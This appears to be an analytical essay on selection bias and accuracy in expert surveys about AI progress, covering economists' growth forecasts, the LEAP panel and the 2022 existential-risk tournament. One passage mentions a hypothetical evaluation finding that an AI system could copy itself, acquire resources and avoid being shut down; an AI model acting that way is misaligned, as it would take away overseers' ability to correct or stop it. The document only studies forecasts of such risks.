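Only 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, compared with 10% to 15% in the surveys of AI authors. One reason is that it took about eight hours. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour, which probably appeals more to junior academics than to prominent ones. They invited every living Nobel laureate in economics they could reach and many other prominent economists. This group made up 11% of the economists invited, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample.

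The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of experienced economists and North Americans. This lowered the growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, which suggests that the underrepresented economists are more doubtful about growth. But it also lowered the forecast share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. The absent economists may therefore expect AI to displace more workers without producing much more growth.

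These shifts depend on a few people. The most heavily weighted economist accounted for about 6% of the total weight, 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted one. Reweighting also can't correct for interest in the subject. Economists who work on AI made up 35% of the sample but only 22% of those invited, and an economist who thinks AI is a fad is surely less likely to spend eight hours forecasting its effects.

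If that kept many doubters away, skepticism about AI's impact would still be common even if they were included, because economists who think AI will stall would probably expect slow growth too. But including them could reverse the finding that economists aren't especially doubtful about AI's capabilities. If economists responded at the overall rate of 3%, and those who didn't answer would have given moderate or rapid progress an average chance of 40%, the average for all invited economists would be about 41% rather than 61%.

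The sample of AI experts is no more reliable. Karger and colleagues sent invitations to about 2,200 people at AI companies, and 30 completed the survey. Because the sample was too small, they didn't reweight the AI experts' answers. So although the near-identical 61% and 62% are good evidence about the people who answered, they are weak evidence that the two professions agree.

The conclusion about impact is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing professions. Respondents had to assume rapid progress when they gave the 3.5%, whether or not they thought it likely. Non-response could have hidden a widespread expectation of explosive growth among economists only if large numbers of those who expect it didn't respond. That seems unlikely, since they had the strongest reason to take part.

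### Slow diffusion and where economists' doubt comes from

Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow diffusion, the long delay between inventing a technology and benefiting from it. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also said that power plants and data centers take years to build, and that an aging population would hold growth back. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so.

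Their forecasts of AI use fit this argument. Generative AI assisted about 3% of American work hours in 2024. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected it to assist 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. That would leave more than a third of work hours unassisted about two decades after machines had overtaken people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

But slow diffusion only postpones growth, so it can't fully explain the forecast. Suppose the benefits of rapid AI progress take 40 years to arrive, as the benefits of electricity did in factories. Economists expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress. If that gap lasted all 40 years, the economy would end up about 80% larger than under slow progress. That gain is large, but tiny compared with what models of explosive growth predict. Economists who gave this forecast must also think that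 AI's eventual benefit is limited, perhaps because some human work will remain a bottleneck.

The historical comparison may also not apply to the AI in the rapid scenario. AI that runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive could presumably help factory owners work out a better layout, which electricity couldn't do. It couldn't make a regulator approve a drug sooner or persuade patients to trust a robot, so some delay would remain, but we can't tell from history how much.

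Doubts about AI's effect on growth can't be what brought most economists to economics. Of the economists Karger and colleagues invited, 57% had more than 20 years of experience, so they chose their careers around 2005 or earlier, when very few people worried about that effect. Like Acemoglu, they don't count as missing skeptics.

It seems more likely that economists learned to doubt from economic history, as the examples they cite suggest. But people without their training gave fairly similar forecasts. Under rapid progress, superforecasters and economists (before reweighting) both expected 4.0% growth in 2045–2049, and the public expected 4.5%. If training in economics caused the doubt, the public should have expected much faster growth. Perhaps anyone who looks at a century of growth at 2% or 3% will hesitate to predict 30%. The survey may have encouraged this by showing every respondent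 a chart of past growth next to the question.

Doubt that economists have learned should respond to new evidence, and Casselman's headline, which begins "Economists Once Dismissed", suggests that their attitude to AI is changing. They may have revised their view of the technology rather than of its effects. In February 2026, economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in the survey by Karger and colleagues, but their growth forecasts were much the same as in that survey.

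## Whether other fields lean the opposite way

The argument about absent doubters also applies to believers who leave other fields. If economists and linguists who think AGI is near move into AI, the colleagues they leave behind will be more doubtful on average than the profession was before. Anyone who then asks those colleagues for an outside opinion on AI will get one that leans toward doubt. Samuel Bowman's move from a university to Anthropic had this effect on academic NLP, though only by one person.

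### When believers leave

Superforecasters are a common example of a group that leans the opposite way, because in a 2022 tournament they gave AI a much lower chance of causing human extinction than experts did. In an online discussion of that result, one commenter said that people are more likely to become AI safety experts if they overestimate the risk. Another replied that selection could also affect the forecasters, since those who took the risk seriously might have left general forecasting for AI safety.

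The reply is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is small unless a large share of the worried forecasters left. As AI Impacts argues, selection distorts a large remaining group much less than the small group people join. In the example of 1,000 people, about 61% of the believers would have had to go into AI for the share of believers among everyone else to fall from 30% to 15%.

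Superforecasters are a small group, though. If 30 out of 100 forecasters were worried, the departure of 18 worried ones would be enough to halve the worried share. But people keep the title when they leave general forecasting. They earn it by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament run by an American intelligence agency, or by doing very well on a public forecasting site. A superforecaster who later took a job in AI safety could still be surveyed as one, though she might be too busy to answer, or might answer as an expert instead.

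The experts in the 2022 tournament were probably a more selected group than the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The share among AI researchers in general is probably lower than 42%.

### Adding a field of doubters

A pollster who knows that AI attracts believers might try to balance the sample by adding people from a field that attracts doubters. Suppose 10% of the 700 doubters and 2% of the 300 believers go into such a field.

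| | Believers | Doubters | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| AI | 90 | 35 | 72% |
| Rival field | 6 | 70 | 8% |
| Both fields pooled | 96 | 105 | 48% |
| Neither field | 204 | 595 | 26% |

Pooling the two fields gives 48%, which is closer to the truth than 72% but still 18 points too high. Weighting the fields equally gives 40%. The two errors are in opposite directions, but they need not be the same size. The pollster would have to give the rival field about 65% of the weight to get the right answer, and nobody could choose that weight without already knowing how strongly each field attracts each kind of person.

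The 799 people in neither field come much closer to the truth, because the two fields took only a fifth of the population and the departing doubters partly offset the departing believers. In real life, however, these people would probably know less about AI than people in either field, so a pollster who relied on them would have a less biased sample but a less informed one.

### Four professions on one panel

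If real fields sorted people this strongly, a survey that asked several professions the same questions should find large differences between them. The best test so far is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues described its first three monthly surveys in November 2025.

The team looked for four kinds of expert. The computer scientists were mainly highly cited AI researchers and lead authors on top-rated conference papers. The economists included highly cited authors on technology and members of a standing panel of prominent American economists. For industry, the team sought people who had helped build leading models, along with technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it randomly chose research staff from 62 think tanks and think-tank programs that work on AI.

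| Profession | People in the sampling frame | Participants in the sampling table | Participants as share of frame | Experts who completed a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7% | 339 |

The two counts of participants differ by 59, and Murphy and colleagues don't explain why. The difference can't come from their moving some people to another profession after learning where they now worked, because that leaves the total unchanged. The extra 59 probably came from outside the four frames. The team also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and 172 people whom respondents had recommended. If the sampling table leaves out all 12, then 47 of the 172 (27%) must have joined.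 That is far above the 7% for the frames, but people may well be more willing to join something a colleague has suggested.

The team asked each respondent to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This seems a good way to find doubters, since most believers must know a few, but anyone recommended had to belong to one of the four professions or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for students and recent graduates). Someone whose doubts had ended her research career early would rarely have qualified.

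Experts receive about $167 for each survey, and the team awards prizes for accuracy. It scores forecasts of yes-or-no events by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, and 0.25 if she says 10% or 50%. A skeptic who exaggerated her doubts would therefore expect a worse score, as would an enthusiast who exaggerated in the other direction. The incentive is presumably weaker for questions about 2040, which the team can't score for another 14 years.

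The team also reweighted the answers to match the people it had originally planned to invite, and gave each of the four professions equal weight. Two of the corrections were large. People with ties to effective altruism, a category that included anyone working on AI safety, made up about 28% of respondents but 14% of the planned invitees, which implies that they were more than twice as likely to take part as people without such ties. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the planned invitees, so they were less than half as likely to take part as everyone else.

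Most people would expect these two groups to believe in rapid progress, and one was overrepresented while the other was underrepresented. Correcting for both, and for traits such as age and experience, usually did not change the median forecast. The largest change in any expert forecast was about 0.4 standard deviations.

### How far the professions differed

Fourteen of the questions, such as what share of taxi rides driverless cars will provide, had answers that clearly pointed toward faster or slower progress. Most asked about several dates or percentiles, so together they produced 68 forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the six possible pairs of the four professions on each forecast, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant.

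If the professions held identical views, chance would produce about 20 significant results at the threshold the team used. The other 12 could reflect a few real differences. They could also be luck, because the same people answered all the questions, and a person who expects many driverless taxis in 2027 will expect many in 2030 too. Either way, the result doesn't support the popular idea that economists are skeptical of AI progress and company employees are enthusiastic. It also fits the later survey, in which economists and AI experts expected similar progress in AI but different amounts of growth from it.

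The professions looked alike even though individual experts disagreed. A quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to make up at least half of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. Across all questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. One respondent called the scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". The panel evidently includes both believers and doubters, but knowing someone's profession is little help in guessing which they are.

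LEAP could still have missed moderate differences. With two groups of 70 people, a survey has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap on a yes-or-no question only if the gap is about 23 percentage points or more. It would almost certainly detect the gap between the two fields in the example, 72% against 8%, but it could easily miss a gap of 10 or 15 points, which would matter a good deal to anyone averaging the groups.

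One of the most relevant questions was badly suited to finding differences. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow. The first version of the paper treated these figures as the chance of each scenario, and the institute changed the wording after readers objected. An economist who thinks rapid progress is impossible might still predict that a fifth of the panel will say it has happened. She and a colleague at an AI lab could disagree about AI and still give the same answer if they have similar impressions of the panel.

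### Superforecasters and the public

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Neither group entered a profession because of its views on AI, so both are useful for comparison.

Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. If someone picked one expert and one superforecaster at random, the expert would expect more progress about 55% of the time. But the medians for individual questions could be far apart, and not always in the same direction:

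| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved American drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

The public differed from the experts more consistently, expecting less progress in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. Selection would produce roughly this pattern, because the public is so large that losing a few thousand believers to AI work can't have changed its average opinion. We would also expect this pattern if experts know things about AI that other people don't.

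The gap doesn't seem to come from poor forecasting skill. Murphy and colleagues had earlier forecasts from 832 of the public respondents on subjects such as the weather and share prices. The more accurate half didn't expect systematically more or less AI progress than the other half. Expertise could still explain the gap, because a person can be good at predicting share prices and know very little about AI.

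The superforecasters are a more useful comparison. The team reports inviting 67, and nearly all of them took part, so non-response can hardly have distorted their answers. They also work hard at forecasting, and spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as the experts. If strong selection had pushed the experts' forecasts far from those of other well-informed people, the superforecasters should have disagreed with the experts more often than they did. However, the superforecasters may have deferred to expert opinion, which would bring the two groups' forecasts closer whether or not the experts were right.

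### The surveys of 2026

The first three surveys didn't ask when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked that in the spring of 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

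Three years is a tiny difference for a forecast like this, but the superforecasters gave the earlier date, even though they had more often expected less progress than the experts in 2025. If many people who believe in AGI had left general forecasting, we would expect the remaining forecasters to give later dates than the experts.

The dates also show that LEAP hasn't lost its doubters. The median of 2050 is 24 years away, so the typical expert on the panel is a timeline skeptic, at least about AI this capable. Doubters may still be underrepresented, but a panel that had driven most of them away would be unlikely to have given such a late date.

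Other surveys cover subjects on which the professions seem more likely to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers recursive self-improvement, about which academics were more skeptical than lab researchers in the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey with questions about the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, both from any cause and as a direct result of AI. Professions that agree about driverless taxis could disagree sharply about those risks. The overrepresentation of people with ties to effective altruism might also matter more on questions of risk than it did on questions of progress.

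The June report includes the first repeat of an earlier question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. If the average forecast rises, the institute can check whether the doubters changed their minds or stopped answering.

### Why the professions look alike

Beliefs about AI may have little to do with which profession people enter. The people LEAP originally set out to invite had an average of 14 years' experience, so many of them chose their work before they had much reason to think about AGI. If so, career choice hasn't made economists more doubtful by drawing believers into AI, or computer scientists less doubtful by keeping doubters away. People in both fields would have seen much the same news about AI since then.

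But LEAP sampled selectively within professions. It looked for economists who write about AI or technology, and later added people who had attended events on the economics of AI and automation. Of the 773 economists in the sampling frame, at most 117 (15%) came from lists that didn't require a connection to AI or automation. The think-tank staff also worked mainly on AI. An economist who thinks AI is a passing fad is unlikely to write papers about it, so the sorting may happen within each profession, when people choose their topics.

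This could hide a large difference between professions. Suppose 20% of all economists and 50% of all computer scientists expect AGI within 20 years. Economists can easily avoid the subject, so suppose the believers among them are six times as likely as the doubters to work on AI. Computer scientists often work on AI for other reasons, so suppose believers there are only 1.5 times as likely as doubters to do so. A survey of people who work on AI would then find 60% believers in both professions.

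Non-response is a less convincing explanation of the similarity, though it could well have affected the forecasts, since only about 7% of the people in the frames took part. If doubters refuse at the same rate in every profession, the professions won't end up looking alike. If 20% of economists and 50% of computer scientists are believers, as before, and believers are three times as likely as doubters to reply, the survey would find 43% believers among economists and 75% among computer scientists, which is a slightly larger gap. Believers would have to be about 20 times as likely to reply before the figures came close, at 83% and 95%. Such a panel would have almost no doubters, and LEAP's panel has more than that.

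Uneven refusal could still skew the comparison between fields, for example if doubtful economists were much less willing to reply than doubtful computer scientists. Economists and computer scientists took part at almost the same rate, but we can't tell from that whether the same kinds of people refused in both fields.

The survey may also have brought the answers closer together. Every respondent saw the same background information, usually including past figures for what they were forecasting. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the forecasts less independent. For instance, people forecasting the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 saw a starting figure of 2%. The median expert forecast 18% and the median member of the public 10%, so the shared figure didn't erase the differences between those groups, though it may have reduced smaller ones.

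Sorting by topic seems the most serious of these problems, because it comes from how the team built its lists, and reweighting the answers to match those lists can't correct it. LEAP is therefore good evidence that people who work on AI in different professions don't hold very different views about its progress. It is much weaker evidence about economists who have never written about AI, who are the people the symmetry argument is about.

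The institute could check some of this with data it already has. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first month and the second. If the people who dropped out had given slower forecasts than those who stayed, doubters are leaving the panel and have probably been refusing to join it too. The institute could also compare economists from the general panel with economists who study AI. But only about 60 people from the general panel were in the sampling frame, and if they took part at the same rate as other economists, about five answered, so the institute would need to recruit many more.

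### Fields the panel doesn't cover

LEAP's four groups don't include one for cognitive scientists, linguists or AI ethicists, the academics best known for doubting AI. Some of them may have joined as part of another group. The search for highly cited computer scientists included papers on natural language processing, so it could have found computational linguists. The policy group includes staff of AI Now and the Data & Society Research Institute, which study many of the same harms as AI ethicists. But a few such people, counted as computer scientists or policy experts, aren't enough to show what their own fields believe.

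Nobody has tested the fields that most plausibly lean the opposite way, such as linguistics and cognitive science. Economists also had a reputation for skepticism, but their answers to LEAP's questions about AI progress were hard to tell apart from everyone else's. The same might be true of linguists and cognitive scientists, or they might be as doubtful as their reputation suggests, since their training bears more directly on whether machines can think.

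Finding out wouldn't be very expensive. At LEAP's rate of $2,000 per expert per year, 70 people from each of the three fields would cost $420,000 a year, plus prizes and staff time. A sample of that size could detect a gap as large as the one in the example, but not a modest one. The institute should pick names at random from the membership lists of general academic societies. If it instead searched for linguists who have written about AI, it would find people with strong opinions and miss most of the profession.

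## Whether counting the doubters would have made forecasts more accurate

Recruiting linguists and cognitive scientists would show only how many of them doubt AI. To learn whether their doubts would improve a forecast, we need doubters and believers to predict the same events, and then we have to wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute has the best record of such predictions, from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters were much more doubtful about AI than the experts were.

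Superforecasters' predictions give a rough idea of how accuracy changes when a panel becomes more doubtful. But superforecasters aren't the skeptics missing from the AI field, since most of them would have worked on something else whatever they thought of AI.

### A tournament with doubters in it

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared.

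In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, explained how it found the experts. The institute wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks who worked on one of the threats, and asked its contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which were experts. Karger calls the result "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on forecasts. Finding people through contacts may be why so many of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup.

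Participants first gave their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of their own kind, in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. These are the main estimates, with the AI rows showing the answers of the AI experts:

| Chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of people dying within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
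| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| At least 10% of people dying because of AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The agreement about asteroids suggests that the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. But astronomers have published estimates of that risk, which both groups could look up, and nobody has similar estimates for AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So part of the gap on AI may come from a general sense of how fragile the world is.

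The superforecasters also expected AI to develop more slowly. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, gives median dates of 2046 for AI experts and 2060 for superforecasters. The forecasts were for when a single system would pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions from many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game quickly. Both dates were more than two decades away, so the typical AI expert in the tournament was also a timeline skeptic, though a milder one than the typical superforecaster.

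Only nine AI experts answered that question, and some questions had fewer answers. Among five of them, the median forecast was a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When the institute asked the same question in a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered, and their median was 5%. The superforecasters said about 3% both times. A reader who saw only the first result, from five experts, would have thought the two groups disagreed enormously about growth.

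The organizers paid participants for persuasive explanations, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

### Eight weeks of argument

One possible reason is that the participants hadn't listened to each other very carefully. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

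The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that left the human population tiny or destitute for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
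| AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' final forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150. The concerned group's forecasts changed only slightly, and the skeptics had little to do with that change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

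These skeptics knew the case for worrying. They put in more than twice as many hours as the other side, and both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. This is better evidence than Field's finding about "instrumental convergence", because these doubters had definitely met the arguments. But the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, which would tend to exclude anyone recently persuaded by a good argument. So we know that a person can study the case for AI risk for 80 hours and remain unconvinced, but not how common that is.

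To look for short-term causes of the disagreement, the institute also asked the participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates a lot. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group would worry somewhat less.

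On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The answer could make a skeptic ten times more worried, but going from 0.1% to 1% closes less than one point of the gap, and the skeptics didn't expect it to happen.

The skeptics expected a much longer delay between very capable AI and AI that runs the world, and they doubted that AI would develop goals that led to extinction or could easily kill everyone. Little of the disagreement was about what AI would be like in 2030, and both groups put the chance of very capable AI arriving this century at around 90%. The skeptics count as risk skeptics, at least about this century, but the table doesn't show whether they were also timeline skeptics.

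The skeptics look less skeptical when they forecast over a thousand years. The 30% and 40% estimates cover more outcomes than the earlier figures, including AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable, so the extra time explains only part of the convergence. Still, someone who gives a 30% chance of such outcomes isn't dismissing the subject, and one skeptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

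The institute attributes the remaining disagreement to differences in outlook. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought about how large mammals went extinct after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

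Another good predictor of whether people in either group would change their minds was a change of mind among their peers. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that there is new information. That is reasonable, but it means that a community without doubters also lacks the people whose changes of mind would be most informative to other doubters.

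Including both sides doesn't by itself produce a usable estimate. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for very unequal probabilities, is 1.5%. The median of a mixed panel would be even worse. If the two groups' answers didn't overlap, the median for 12 skeptics and 10 concerned participants would be a skeptic's number, but for 10 skeptics and 12 concerned participants it would be perhaps a hundred times higher.

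### Forecasts of what AI could do

The tournament's short-term questions can tell us more about accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. On AI, these are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

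| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

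Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters, who were more doubtful, were further off. Treating the four outcomes as yes-or-no events and scoring them by squared error, as LEAP does, gives the experts an average score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, where lower is better. A panel that weighted the two groups equally would have scored 0.69, so adding the doubters would have made the experts' forecast worse.

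Averaging usually helps because some people guess too high and others too low. Across the whole tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But when both groups err in the same direction, any mixture of their forecasts will be further from the truth than the better group's alone.

The four AI outcomes are weaker evidence than they look because they aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains all four. If progress had unexpectedly stalled instead, the superforecasters would have looked right on every question.

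*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar surprise in an earlier contest. In 2021, forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but this time experts underestimated it even more. So experts don't reliably predict faster progress than general forecasters do, and a pollster can't assume that general forecasters will be the more skeptical group.

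Published AI authors have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, and models could do it by 2024 at the latest. By October 2023 their other forecasts had also become bolder. Grace and colleagues report that authors then gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website by 2028.

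The same authors have also moved their date for machines that can do every task. Portfolio gives it as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, then 2047 and then 2042. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Nobody can call the 2061 forecast wrong yet, because the machines don't exist. But a good forecaster shouldn't be able to guess which way her next revision will go. If she expects to name an earlier date next year, she should name it now. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were too late, although the authors could also have overreacted to ChatGPT.

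LEAP's panel began in 2025, after everyone had seen what language models could do, and it still underestimated them. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

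One reader pointed out that the hardest set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means solving five. The previous best models had each solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is a possible but weak explanation. The problems change every few months, so later models could do worse on a harder set, but the institute will count at least 33% as the result for 2026.

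In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which was already above the public's forecast for December. More doubters on the panel would have made the forecasts more accurate only if progress had almost stopped in May.

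In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also criticizes his own predictions for the end of 2026 as too slow.

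This suggests that more timeline skeptics would have made forecasts of AI capabilities less accurate, provided that people who expect AGI late also expect low test scores, which some don't. Marcus thinks benchmarks reveal little about general intelligence, so he could have predicted high scores without changing his view of AGI. Risk skeptics would probably have made less difference, since the tournament's least worried forecasters mostly agreed with its most worried ones on 45 short-term questions.

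### Where slower forecasts did better

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more skeptical than the climate experts and came closer to the actual results, though both groups were far too optimistic. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

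Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. So the superforecasters' doubt about AI wasn't a sign of poor forecasting in general. They seem to have applied the sensible assumption that things usually change slowly to one of the few subjects where it failed.

That assumption may hold better for how much people use AI than for what AI can do. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes weak demand for several products built on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity had struggled to win users, and a trial that let people buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT had disappointing results. Coding agents, however, improved greatly over the same period.

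This fits Narayanan's argument that adoption lags well behind invention, but the evidence is thin. It covers only a few products, and Observer also describes a success, Walmart's own chatbot, which roughly half of the company's app users had tried. Skeptics also weren't the only ones to anticipate the slow rollout. Observer credits AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that predicted very fast progress, with expecting agents to have uneven success.

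Forecasts about productivity are harder to grade. Acemoglu's low estimate covers ten years, and little more than two have passed. He expects such a small effect each year that ordinary ups and downs in productivity growth would hide it. Even an effect ten times as large would be hard to detect this early, so it is too early to tell whether impact skeptics are right.

Doubters have been most clearly right about the deadlines that prominent people in AI have missed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions and had graded five by September. It counts the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal as correct. The four misses are Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that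 agents would join the workforce in 2025.

One success out of five is a poor record, but the site is anonymous and picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the rashest. All five also claimed that AI would achieve something by a certain date. The site has not yet graded anyone who wrongly predicted that AI *wouldn't* do something, as nearly all the superforecasters did about the Olympiad.

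Some forecasts also miss by only months. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If that's accurate, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was wrong about the industry in 2025 but right about his own company soon afterwards. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18. Also in January 2026, Amodei said that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months. By Todd's rule, that could take until 2029.

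AI 2027 allows a more careful test, because it contains many numerical predictions that its authors later graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75% based on preliminary analysis. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about the summer of 2027 to late 2028. They expect it to take longer than this calculation implies, because they think growth in computing power will slow.

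If progress really ran at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, anyone who had expected between 50% and 100% of that pace was closer to the truth than the scenario was. Including a few people who expected half the pace would have improved the forecast, but including people who expected AI to stall could easily have made it too slow.

Whether a panel needs more doubters therefore depends on who is already on it. AI 2027 and the forecasts by leaders of AI companies could have benefited from some. The experts in the tournament and on LEAP already underestimated how fast capabilities would advance.

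### From test scores to AGI

Test scores are only loosely connected with a date for AGI, so people who were wrong about MATH may or may not be wrong about AGI. Some cognitive work may be much harder to automate than test problems. Several skeptics in the 2023 project expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still need a person. If they're right, models could keep beating benchmark forecasts and still take decades to handle those tasks.

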